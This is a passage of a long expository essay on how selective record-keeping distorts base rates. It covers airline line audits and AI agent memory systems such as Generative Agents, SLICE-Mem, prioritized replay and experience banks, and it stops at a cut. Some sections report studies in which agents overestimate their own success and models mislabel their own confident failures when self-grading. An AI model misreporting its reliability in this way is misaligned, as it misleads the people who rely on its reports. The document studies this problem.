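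Many crews do seem to relax when observed. Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of flights in the Collaborative's archive, and some crews openly discussed breaking the rules in front of them. Observation therefore does not suppress all bad habits, but we cannot tell from this how many it does suppress. If crews are more careful when watched, the true error rates are higher than the published ones.

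The FAA argues that workers soon go back to behaving normally when colleagues rather than auditors observe them, but gives no measurements. Comparing flight recorder data from observed and unobserved flights would test this. The comparison is difficult because the forms, which are anonymous to encourage crews to behave normally, contain no dates or flight numbers to match to the recordings.

Voluntary participation could also bias the sample, since crews with something to hide may refuse, but the effect is small if few do. If 5% of crews refused and all of them would have made an error, the error rate across all crews would be 81% instead of an observed 80%. Klinect and colleagues report that refusals are rare and advise suspending an audit if there are many.

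### Cost and frequency

Joseph and Moulin put the cost of an audit at roughly €350,000, or about €1,200 per flight for an audit of 300 flights. An airline needs two audits to measure any improvement. One airline in ICAO's paper reported a similar cost, $1,000, for each line check, and found those checks of little use.

An audit takes six to twelve months from planning to final report, and the FAA recommends one every three years. The FAA also advises waiting at least a year after a serious accident, because pilots will be unusually sensitive to observation. Between audits, the airline must rely on recorders and pilots' reports.

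Airlines have nonetheless extended the method to maintenance, ground handling and other work. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), still warns that an absence of accidents does not mean an absence of risk, and describes the highest risks as "shaped by normal work under normal conditions". This view supports the aim of the audits but is not evidence of how well they achieve it.

### What observers choose to write down

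Observers in the cockpit also filter what gets recorded. Joseph and Moulin argue that checklist errors, which audits find to be among the most common, are only the most *observed*, because a missed checklist item is easy to see. They also question a finding that only 2% of errors occur while taxiing in after landing, since observers may be tired by then. When cleaning the data, analysts can delete a wrongly recorded error or code one that appears only in the written account, but they can't restore something the observer never noticed.

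Observers must also infer pilots' intentions from their behaviour, for instance when a crew omits the same announcement four or five times. Klinect conceded that this method is "not perfect". Joseph and Moulin recommend interviewing the pilots about their decisions after landing, but the developers rejected this because it would make the flight feel like a test and might bias the observer's account.

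American Airlines has tried to record successful behaviour more directly. Its observers note actions that help a flight go well, such as updating a plan when conditions change. The airline's *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes a test in which four observers coded the same two written reports. All four agreed on the type of skilled behaviour in 27% of cases, and at least three agreed in 42%. The two most experienced agreed almost every time, so practice seems to help. But all four worked from the same reports, and observers watching the same flight might have written different ones.

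The programme existed to learn from what goes well. Yet when the team cleaned the data from its first 100 flights, it removed 110 of 1,556 entries because they showed only that pilots had followed the airline's procedures.

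## Importance scores in agent memory: Generative Agents and its successors

Software for AI agents often gives each memory an importance score, with low scores for routine events. In some designs a low score only makes a memory harder to retrieve, while in others the software never stores it. Airlines, by contrast, train their audit observers to write up uneventful flights.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this approach. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating the memory of AI systems, counts it among three foundational designs.

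### How Generative Agents scores memories

*Generative Agents* describes a simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, each controlled by a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each character has a memory stream, a complete list of its observations in short sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty".

The stream soon became too long for the context window, and summarising it worked badly. When the model answered from a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella, who works in a café, it gave a vague account of what she was passionate about. A selection of relevant memories led to a more specific answer. The software therefore ranks memories by the sum of three scores:

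- **Recency** falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10, which the language model gives when the software stores the memory. The prompt describes 1 as "purely mundane", like brushing teeth, and 10 as "extremely poignant", like a break-up. Cleaning up a room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date received an 8.
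- **Relevance** measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

The software rescales each score so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds the scores with equal weight. The top-ranked memories go into the model's prompt until the space runs out.

### What happens to one uneventful observation

One of the paper's example observations is that a desk at the library is unoccupied. Suppose the model rates this observation 1 for importance to Klaus, a student, and the highest-rated memory in his stream is a quarrel over a desk, rated 8. Rescaling changes these ratings to 0 and 1. If the two memories are equally recent, the free desk can at most tie the quarrel's retrieval score, and only if it is the most relevant memory in the stream and the quarrel is the least relevant.

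This can distort how often things seem to happen. Suppose Klaus has found a free desk on 98 visits and quarrelled over a desk on two, and another character asks him how hard it is to get one. If all 100 memories are about equally relevant and recent, and the prompt has room for 20, it will include both quarrels and 18 of the visits when he found a free desk. Quarrels occurred on 2% of the visits but make up 10% of the memories in the prompt.

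Recency can widen the gap because it depends on how long ago the agent last retrieved a memory. Before rescaling, a memory last retrieved an hour ago has a recency score of 0.995, while one last retrieved a week ago scores 0.43.

The importance scores also determine when an agent reflects, a process in which the model draws general conclusions from recent memories and stores them as new ones. An agent reflects when the importance scores of its latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. Passing that threshold takes 19 events rated 8 or 151 events rated 1, so an agent reflects less often when little of importance happens to it.

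Reflection starts with the 100 most recent memories, regardless of importance, so it can include the free desk. But the model then names the three "most salient" questions that those memories could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software retrieves memories for each question using the ranking described above, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the memories that support each one. These conclusions are unlikely to mention or cite the free desk.

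Park and colleagues had a good reason to look beyond frequency. When the model had only observations, it chose Wolfgang as the person Klaus would most like to spend an hour with, because the two met most often, though they were dormitory neighbours who only passed each other. When it also had reflections, it chose Maria, who shared Klaus's interest in research. Although frequency is a poor guide to friendship, it is all that a base rate measures.

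The free desk is still recorded in the stream, however, so software that read the whole stream could count all 100 visits, just as the Challenger commission could go back to the full list of launches.

Park and colleagues tested whether the agents behaved believably by interviewing them about their memories and plans, and by letting the town run for two days of game time. An agent can be believable without knowing how often the library is full, so success on these tests is weak evidence that it remembers base rates. The same scoring would be riskier in an agent that maintains software, because it would probably rate a clean test result about as low as brushing teeth.

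### Filtering before storage

Storing everything uses a lot of resources, and irrelevant entries can crowd out useful ones at retrieval. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing memory often matters more than accumulating it. Some later systems therefore filter entries before storing them.

*SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such system for chat assistants. A small classifier estimates the probability that each user message is worth remembering, based on that message and the one before it. If the estimate is at least 0.2, the message passes to a second program, which extracts the key statements and stores them. In a test on 11,860 user messages, the classifier admitted 28.1%.

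The team trained the classifier on 2,000 labelled messages. Three large language models labelled three quarters of them using written guidelines, and the team kept only messages on which all three agreed. The guidelines exclude greetings, thanks and "trivial one-off events and experiences with no lasting value", and they list "I had toast this morning" as an example of a message to reject.

A human annotator agreed with the language models on 140 of 150 messages. Both applied the same criteria, so this agreement shows only that they interpreted the guidelines similarly. The rejected messages may still have had value.

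On Memora Weekly, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, the filter seemed to help. The system scored 46.6 out of 100 with it and 43.6 without. Part of this gain may be noise, because the same configuration scored 48.5 in another run.

Stricter filtering hurt some kinds of question far more than others. Chen and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9, which cut the share of admitted messages to 13.3%:

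| Type of question | Score with 28.1% admitted | Score with 13.3% admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 50.3 | 45.2 |
| Reasoning | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| Recommending | 48.7 | 48.4 |

A developer who tested only recommendations would have concluded that the stricter filter was almost free.

SLICE-Mem also shows what can happen when a filter excludes a whole class of messages, because it never stores anything the assistant wrote. A second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, includes 56 questions about the assistant's earlier statements. SLICE-Mem answered 14 correctly, while a rival system, A-MEM, answered 55. Another rival, LightMem, answered only nine, so there may be other ways to lose this information. But the exclusion would matter for a working agent, which would normally report in its own messages that a check found nothing.

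Chen and colleagues break down their results by type of question, and none of the types covers things that did not happen.

Other systems delete memories after storing them. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, April 2026) proposes software that scores memories by factors such as frequency of use and relevance, then deletes those with low scores. The paper counts greetings, messages asking whether the assistant is there, and routine progress checks as redundant.

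That last example is a user's question. Deleting it does little harm if the answer remains, but if both are deleted, the memory has no record that anyone checked on the task.

Gu and colleagues tested the system on two sets of about 440,000 records each from a customer-service assistant run by China Mobile. They report a 30% gain in memory efficiency, retrieval 1.31 times as fast, and a 29.2% improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. They also report that the system removed all hazardous content and kept more than 70% of high-value business content. None of these measures concerns events that did not happen. If routine checks count as noise, deleting them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by definition, even if they were useful evidence.

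### A mathematical limit on scores that ignore order

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, November 2026) proved that a family of importance scores must fail on a certain kind of question involving superseded events, which are events that a later one has overridden. Guo and Guo studied logs that record the granting and withdrawal of a computer service's permission to write to a database or other resource. An agent reads what is left of the log and must decide whether the service has permission now.

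Suppose a log has m entries about one service and one resource, where m is odd. The first entry grants access, and the others alternately withdraw and reconfirm it. The last entry is a reconfirmation, so the service has access. A second log is identical except that the last two entries are swapped, so it ends with a withdrawal and the service has no access.

Now suppose the agent's memory has room for b lines and chooses them by a score that ignores their order. The proof then takes three steps:

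1. The agent can tell the two logs apart only if its memory includes at least one of the last two entries, because everything else is the same.
2. There are (m − 1)/2 withdrawals and equally many reconfirmations. The score can't single out the last of either kind, so the chance that the memory includes one of the two decisive entries is at most b divided by (m − 1)/2, which equals 2b/(m − 1).
3. Otherwise the agent can only guess, and half of its guesses will be wrong.

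Averaged over the two logs, the error rate is therefore at least

½ × (1 − 2b/(m − 1)) = ½ − b/(m − 1)

With 65 entries and room for two lines, the agent will be wrong at least 47% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more capable model can't do better, because the memory no longer contains the answer.

The bound applies to any score that a model gives to one line at a time without information about when the line was written. That includes the importance rating in Generative Agents if a system used it alone. The bound does not apply to the full Generative Agents score because that score also includes recency, which depends on order.

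Guo and Guo tested several rules on logs of 128 events, where each rule had room to keep two lines. An exact program, rather than a language model, read the lines that each rule kept. In one test, 9 or 65 of the events concerned the service in question. In another test, a decision by the security office came first, followed by 16 entries from a lower-ranking office that had no power to change it.

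| Rule for choosing two lines | Error with 9 entries | Error with 65 entries | Error with overruled entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer withdrawals to grants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose randomly among lines about this service and resource | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Keep the last two lines of the log | 43% | 14% | 50% |
| Keep the last two lines about this service and resource | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Keep the last line that took effect for each item | 0% | 0% | 0% |
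| Lower bound for rules that ignore order | 25% | 47% | Does not apply |

The first rule is a simple salience filter that treats withdrawals as alarms and keeps only those. The resulting memory always leads to a refusal, which is right for one log in each pair and wrong for the other. Keeping the latest entries instead solves this problem but fails when those entries don't count. The only rule that always worked applied the access policy to every event as it arrived.

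### Keeping the whole log is not always enough

In the same tests, small language models did little better with the full log of 128 events and were wrong 42% to 50% of the time.

Some of these errors were biased towards the alarming entries. In one set of 64-event logs, a service received access, lost it and regained it. A model with 14 billion parameters wrongly refused access in 11 of 19 such cases, and a model with 7 billion did so in 15. An alarming entry about the withdrawal of a different service's access was enough to make the smaller model refuse a service with a valid grant. A complete record can therefore still lead to a biased judgement if its reader gives too much weight to salient lines.

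Stronger models could use longer logs. The 120-billion-parameter reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was 95% accurate on logs of 256 events and 87% accurate on logs of 1,024. When it received a list of current permissions instead of the longer log, it was 99% accurate. Newer models may handle even longer logs, but reading a log takes more computation as it grows, while the list of permissions can stay short.

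Guo and Guo also had the 14-billion-parameter model maintain such a list itself, rewriting it after every 16 events. After 256 events, its decisions were no better than chance. The final list mentioned the service and resource in question in only 8 of 80 cases, although it used an average of only 171 of the 256 available tokens. Guo and Guo had instructed the model to drop superseded facts, but it also dropped items it judged inactive, and dropped items never returned to the list.

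When the model was shown the events one line at a time, it extracted the details correctly from 35,743 of 35,744 lines. Its decisions were 80% accurate when ordinary code used those details to update the list, but only 59% accurate when the model had to apply the updates itself. Accuracy was about 70% when the model wrote the new values but the software prevented it from deleting any items, so deletion explained only part of the drop.

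Another approach was to keep the full log and choose lines only after the question was known. A program selected every line that could affect the answer, usually about three. These lines were enough for an exact reader to answer all 160 test questions. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 78% correctly after 256 events, about the same as with the code-maintained list. This supports storing everything, as Generative Agents does, but only if the retrieval software can identify the kinds of evidence that matter.

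### What carries over to uneventful events

Guo and Guo's logs also contain null events, their term for lines that change nothing. No question in the study is about them. The best rule in their table can discard all of them and still produce correct answers to every question, so the study gives no evidence that losing null events does harm. Losing them may be harmless for an agent that only needs to know the current state.

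The bound doesn't apply to questions about frequency either. It depends on the answer changing when two events are swapped, but 20 anomalies in 1,000 checks is a rate of 2% in any order.

It does apply when a clean result overrides an earlier fault. Suppose a program's login test alternately fails and passes as developers break and repair the login code. Each failure then corresponds to a withdrawal and each pass to a reconfirmation. If the agent's memory ranks failures above passes and ignores their order, the agent may believe that login is still broken long after the last repair, even though the latest pass, which looks uneventful, shows that it works.

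The reasoning behind the bound also applies here. If two histories leave the same lines in memory, no reader can tell them apart, so a reader can't count the clean checks from a log that omits them.

Guo and Guo's solution was to store whatever the later answer depends on. If the question will be how often backups fail, running totals of backups and failures are enough. But the designer has to anticipate the question, because totals for the whole year will not show whether failures were more common on Mondays.

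### Prioritized experience replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes an older method that also favours surprising events but corrects for doing so. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The programs in the paper learn to play Atari video games. Each program stores its experiences as small steps, consisting of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and learns by replaying samples of these steps.

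Earlier programs replayed all stored steps with equal probability. Schaul and colleagues gave each step a priority p based on how far its outcome differed from the program's prediction. The probability of choosing step i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where α controls how strongly the program favours surprising steps. At α = 0, every step has the same chance.

Without a correction, the program would learn as though surprising outcomes were more common than they are. The method therefore multiplies the effect of each replayed step by a weight,

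wᵢ = (1/N × 1/P(i))^β

where N is the number of stored steps. When β = 1, the weights fully cancel the uneven sampling. This is the same idea as the Horvitz–Thompson correction, which divides by the probability of selection.

Suppose a program has stored 1,000 steps, of which 20 are surprising, and each surprising step is 18 times as likely to be replayed as an ordinary one. Surprising steps will make up about 27% of the replays, the same share that anomalies had in the filtered log described at the start. With β = 1, each replayed surprising step gets 1/18 the weight of an ordinary one, which reduces their total influence to 2%, their share of the stored steps.

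The program still benefits from prioritizing surprising steps, because it replays them more often but changes less each time. Adding prioritized replay to a standard learning program improved its score in 41 of 49 games and raised the median score from 48% to 106% of human level. The researchers allowed some bias early in training by starting β at 0.4 or 0.5 and gradually raising it to 1, on the theory that a small bias matters little while the program is still changing quickly.

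The correction works because the software calculates every probability itself and never lets one fall to zero. Schaul and colleagues also tested a version that always replayed the most surprising step. They found that steps with a small error on the first visit might not be replayed for a long time, and in practice possibly never. Generative Agents has a similar weakness because it always takes the top-ranked memories. A memory below the cut-off for a given question has no chance of being retrieved, so no weight can correct for its omission.

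Deleting memories makes the problem permanent. The Atari programs kept only their latest million steps, discarding the oldest rather than the least interesting. Schaul and colleagues suggested that priorities could also guide deletion, but warned that erasing a memory is "a more final decision" than replaying it less often and might require more effort to preserve variety.

Neither Generative Agents nor SLICE-Mem reweights its memories in this way. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of weights to language models, but during training, where they scale the changes to the model. Text in a prompt has no such weight, so when a model reads about one quarrel and one free desk, nothing in the prompt indicates that the free desk should count several times.

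A text memory could come close by storing a random 5% of routine events and labelling each one as representing 20. SLICE-Mem can't do this as it stands, because its classifier rejects every message that scores below a fixed threshold, however many similar messages there are.

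## Stored experience: keeping successes and keeping failures

Many agents store records of whole tasks, or lessons drawn from them, in an experience bank that they consult when a similar task comes up. Developers often fill these banks with successes because they want the agent to repeat what worked. This can make the agent better at its next task, but successes then make up a much larger share of the bank than of the agent's actual attempts.

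### Why storing every attempt can do harm

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the best case for filtering in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They tested three agents built mainly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. For every new task, the software retrieved one to four similar past tasks and put them in the prompt, with their outputs, as examples to follow.

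The team compared four policies. The first added nothing to the starting examples, and the second stored every attempt. The third used a language model to judge which attempts to store. The fourth, strict selection, simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the correct answer.

| Policy | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | CIC-IoT agent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
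| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store only correct attempts | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing, and the third performed almost the same. Strict selection beat storing everything by 26, 18 and 3 percentage points across the three agents. Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from combining selective storage with selective deletion.

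They explain the results with an "experience-following property", meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output. This helps when the old output was correct but leads to error propagation when it was wrong. For example, AgentDriver might retrieve a badly planned path, plan and store a similar one, and then retrieve that new error on a later task.

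To check this, the team replaced the retrieved paths with correct ones and left everything else the same. AgentDriver improved immediately under every policy that stored its own outputs. When it stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between its real performance and its performance with correct paths grew as it worked. Under strict selection, the gap shrank and closed after roughly 2,000 tasks.

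Newer agents also copy their records. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, a November 2026 study of robots with written memories, reports 93 failures in 510 tests. In 41 of those failures, at least a quarter of the robot's target positions lay within a centimetre of a stored one. Copying did not always cause the failure, though. In a nut-tightening task, the robot relied on stored positions just as heavily in its 14 successes as in its six failures.

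How well filtering works depends on the judge. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict judge, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge. The strict judge needs the correct answer, which an agent doing new work rarely has.

The strict policy also keeps all of the agent's failures out of the bank, which for EHRAgent meant about 1,460 of its 2,392 tasks. The agents that stored everything received their failures as examples to imitate, because each entry consisted of a task and an output, with no note of whether the output was right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a record of failure is harmful in itself.

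### Scoring memories by their outcomes

Software can score stored memories and delete the lowest-scoring ones when space runs out, instead of deciding only once whether to store an attempt. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) describes TraceRetain, which scores each memory with a weighted sum of features, including whether the attempt succeeded, how old the memory is, how often the agent has retrieved it, how specific it is and whether it duplicates other memories. One version uses fixed weights that favour successful, specific and frequently used memories and penalise failed, old and redundant ones. Another searches for the weights that work best on 20 practice tasks.

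Reddy tested both versions on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands. The bank could hold 50 memories. In a second test, the software added three made-up failures at the same task after every real memory, so 75% of the memories written were noise.

| Policy | Tasks solved out of 100, normal memory (average of two runs) | Tasks solved out of 100, with false failures | Relevant memories among those retrieved, normal | Relevant memories, with false failures |
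|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 88 | – | – |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Keep the latest 50 | 96 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 97.5 | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceRetain, searched weights | 96 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Under normal conditions, TraceRetain showed no clear advantage beyond saving space. With false failures, it kept retrieving relevant memories while the other policies got worse at this. But a memory counted as relevant only if it recorded a success, so this measure tends to favour policies that delete failures, as TraceRetain does. The number of tasks solved is a fairer measure, and the policies differed too little on it to tell them apart.

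The normal test also provides little evidence about real failures, because there were so few. An agent that solves 97 of 100 tasks produces only three failed attempts to store. Reddy acknowledges that the noisy test was built to suit the method and that it is unknown whether ordinary work produces as much clutter.

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simpler score called Memory Worth. Each memory has two counters. When a task ends, the software divides one unit of credit among the memories it retrieved, and adds it to their success counters if the task succeeded or to their failure counters if it failed. With S as the success count and F as the failure count, the score is

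Memory Worth = S / (S + F)

The software keeps both counts because the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. Counts of 80 and 20 give the same score as counts of 8 and 2, but the result from the smaller counts could easily be luck.

Simsek proved that, under stated conditions, a memory's Memory Worth score converges to the success rate of the tasks for which the software retrieves that memory. In a simulation with 100 memories of known usefulness, the software picked eight at random for each task. After 10,000 tasks, the correlation between the rankings by Memory Worth and by true usefulness was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

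Real agents don't retrieve memories at random, and in another simulation this made the score misleading. Thirty specialist memories were more useful than most, but the software retrieved them only for hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank more useful memories below less useful ones. Comparing memories only on hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below 0.89. An agent that deleted its lowest-scoring memories could therefore lose its best advice for hard tasks.

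The counters could also be added up across all memories to give the total number of successes and failures, since each task adds exactly one unit of credit. If an agent retrieves memories for 100 tasks and succeeds at 40, the totals will be 40 and 60. This works only if every counter is kept. If the software deletes memories that hold 5 units of success and 35 of failure, the remaining counters will show 35 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 58%. Keeping a separate total that remains after memories are deleted would avoid this.

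### Turning failures into lessons

Failures look more useful when software records them as failures. ReasoningBank, which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, introduced, adds lessons to memory after every task:

1. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
2. The model extracts a strategy worth repeating from a success, or a mistake to avoid from a failure.
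3. The software stores each lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation.
4. When a similar task comes up, the software adds the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions.

The team compared this method with two older ones, Synapse and AWM, on 187 online shopping tasks from the WebArena benchmark. Synapse stores past attempts as they happened, and AWM extracts reusable routines from them. Both were designed to use only successful attempts. Without memory, the agent solved 39.0% of the tasks.

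| Memory system | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Adding failures helped ReasoningBank, made little difference to Synapse and hurt AWM. This fits the results for EHRAgent and AgentDriver, since an agent can copy a failed attempt but should avoid what a warning describes. ReasoningBank's gain was small, however, rising from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of six tasks. Lessons from successes had already provided most of the improvement over an agent without memory.

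*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) also found that the best mix of successes and failures depends on the form of the memory. When memories were condensed records of attempts, storing only successes worked best on both models tested. When they were general principles, storing only failures worked best on one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2. When they were short insights, the mix mattered little.

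Lessons from failure can be wrong because the agent has to work out why it failed. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to use a travel certificate to pay for a booking change, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap, because following the stored lesson would repeat the original mistake. Its remedy is to have other models extract and review the lesson before it is stored.

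Lessons from success can be wrong too. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task that asked for a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. The correct answer was none. The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and advised replying "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this advice and replied "N/A" although suitable projects existed, and it failed all eight attempts at each. The developers then hid the answers from the model that wrote the lessons and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Since the developers made both changes together, we can't tell which mattered more.

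Even a memory bank that deliberately keeps failures may not record how often they happen. The system in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) attempts each task eight times and draws lessons from only the best and worst attempts. A task it fails once and a task it fails seven times therefore each supply one success and one failure. Comparing the two attempts may show what went wrong, but not which task is harder.

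### Keeping a check that found nothing

A successful task may include checks that found no problem. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence that leaving these checks out of the record can be harmful, even when the task succeeded.

In the study, researchers gave agents a task after the procedure used in an earlier task had gone out of date. For one comparison, they wrote two versions of the earlier task's history themselves. Both showed the agent taking the action that was correct at the time and receiving an acknowledgement. One version then showed the agent reading back what the system had stored and confirming it was right. The other ended with "Done. The event is scheduled."

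| History of the earlier task | Agents that read back their first change | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the check | 84% | 88% |
| Leaves out the check | 17% | 58% |

These are averages over six models and five kinds of change. Agents that saw the check in the history were much more likely to check their own work, and succeeded more often, even though that check had found nothing wrong. Software that shortens successful records by cutting clean checks may therefore teach the agent to stop checking. The study didn't test deleting checks from histories that agents had produced themselves. When agents did the earlier task on their own, 30% read back their first change on the new task and 46% succeeded.

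### Ledgers of failed experiments

Research produces many failures, and an agent working for days needs to remember what it has already tried. In August 2026, the company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports the results of 153 autonomous research runs by 18 models. Each agent had the code for training a small language model and eight processors, but no internet access. The goal was to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, worked for almost nine days and reached 2,726.

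Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but they treated failed experiments differently. Prime Intellect stresses that a negative result applies only to the recipe, or combination of training settings, on which the agent tested the idea. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one test, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change called row normalization because of errors in its own code.

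Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to old failures when the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting called β2 under a new recipe and set a new record. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made things worse individually but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Kimi K3 also retested past successes, and removed two changes that had led to its previous record because a later change had made them useless.

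As with antidepressant trials, a null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect, which depends on the noise. Training results vary with the seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of this variation, so an agent that trusted it could have dismissed small but real improvements. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 of those runs, the agent also found that results varied slightly even with the same seed. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the agents could detect smaller improvements by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

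A useful ledger of failed attempts would therefore record how each idea was tested as well as the fact that it failed. For β2, the entry might include the recipe in use at the time, the number of seeds, the measured noise and whether the code ran correctly. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on the runs, suggests also stating the conditions that would justify another attempt.

The runs don't show how much good records contribute, because the models that kept and reused their failures well were also the stronger models. They may have won because they designed better experiments and interpreted them more carefully. Luck also affected the results a lot, as two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Nobody gave a weaker model a better ledger or took the ledger away from a stronger one. Holding the model constant and changing only its record-keeping,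 as the commentary proposes, would be a better test.

### Judging oneself from a filtered bank

An agent may also consult its bank to judge whether it can handle a task or should ask for help. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of 1,000 tasks, and its bank keeps 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The bank will hold 360 successes and 60 failures, so it will be about 86% successes. If the agent's success rate were 20% instead, a bank filled the same way would still be about 69% successes.

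The average also hides which tasks are risky. Suppose half of the 1,000 tasks are easy, with a success rate of 70%, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 10%:

| Tasks | True success rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Success rate in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 315 | 15 | 95% |
| Hard | 10% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| All | 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% |

An agent that trusted this bank would treat the hard tasks as a coin toss, although it fails nine out of ten.

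Memory banks that record outcomes accurately can improve an agent's judgement. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a bank of a model's past attempts, each with the model's stated confidence and an outside grade. After the model completes a new task and states its confidence, the software finds the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. The model then reads those cases and revises its estimate. The final figure is the average of the revised estimate and the success rate.

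On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at 25% of its tasks. Its stated confidence typically differed from its actual success rate by about 40 percentage points without the bank and about 10 with it. Shuffling the stored outcomes made the estimate useless, which shows that the benefit depended on the record of what had succeeded and failed.

Grades from a separate language model that agreed with the true outcome 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded itself, the bank did worse than one with no grades, because the model mislabelled exactly the failures it had been confident about. But ReasoningBank worked well with a judge that was right only 72.7% of the time, so grades that are accurate enough for extracting lessons may be too inaccurate for assessing a model's own reliability.

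Half of Zhang and colleagues' estimate counts past outcomes. If the bank stored only successes, all 50 similar cases would be successes, and that half would be 100% for every task, easy or impossible. This follows from their formula, but they don't report testing it.

### Does filtered memory explain overconfidence?

Agents are often overconfident, but the clearest measurements of this come from agents without an experience bank. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

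| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

A bank would have to keep successes about 12 times as readily as failures to produce a gap as large as Gemini's. These agents had no bank, so something else must have caused the gap. One possible cause is how they reviewed the work, since asking them to look for bugs rather than confirm that the solution was correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks.

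Showing a model its failures does not always correct its overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could complete about half. The earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context window. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average.

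None of these studies varied which outcomes an agent's memory kept, and no published experiment appears to have compared an agent's confidence when its bank holds all outcomes with its confidence when the bank holds only successes. The arithmetic shows that a filtered bank contains misleading evidence, but it is unknown how much agents rely on that evidence when they judge themselves.

The software could show an agent only its best attempts as examples and still keep the grade of every attempt to estimate the agent's chances of success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single store could serve both purposes, but they have not tested the combination. They also warn that old grades become less relevant as an agent improves, because those grades describe what is in effect a different model.

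## Session summaries and rewritten memories

An experience bank stores tasks after they end, but an agent can also lose a null result during a task, when compaction replaces part of its session with a summary. Some systems also repeatedly rewrite their long-term memories into shorter or more general ones, a process called consolidation. In both cases, a language model selects what to keep, and each rewrite usually starts from the previous one.

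### How compaction works

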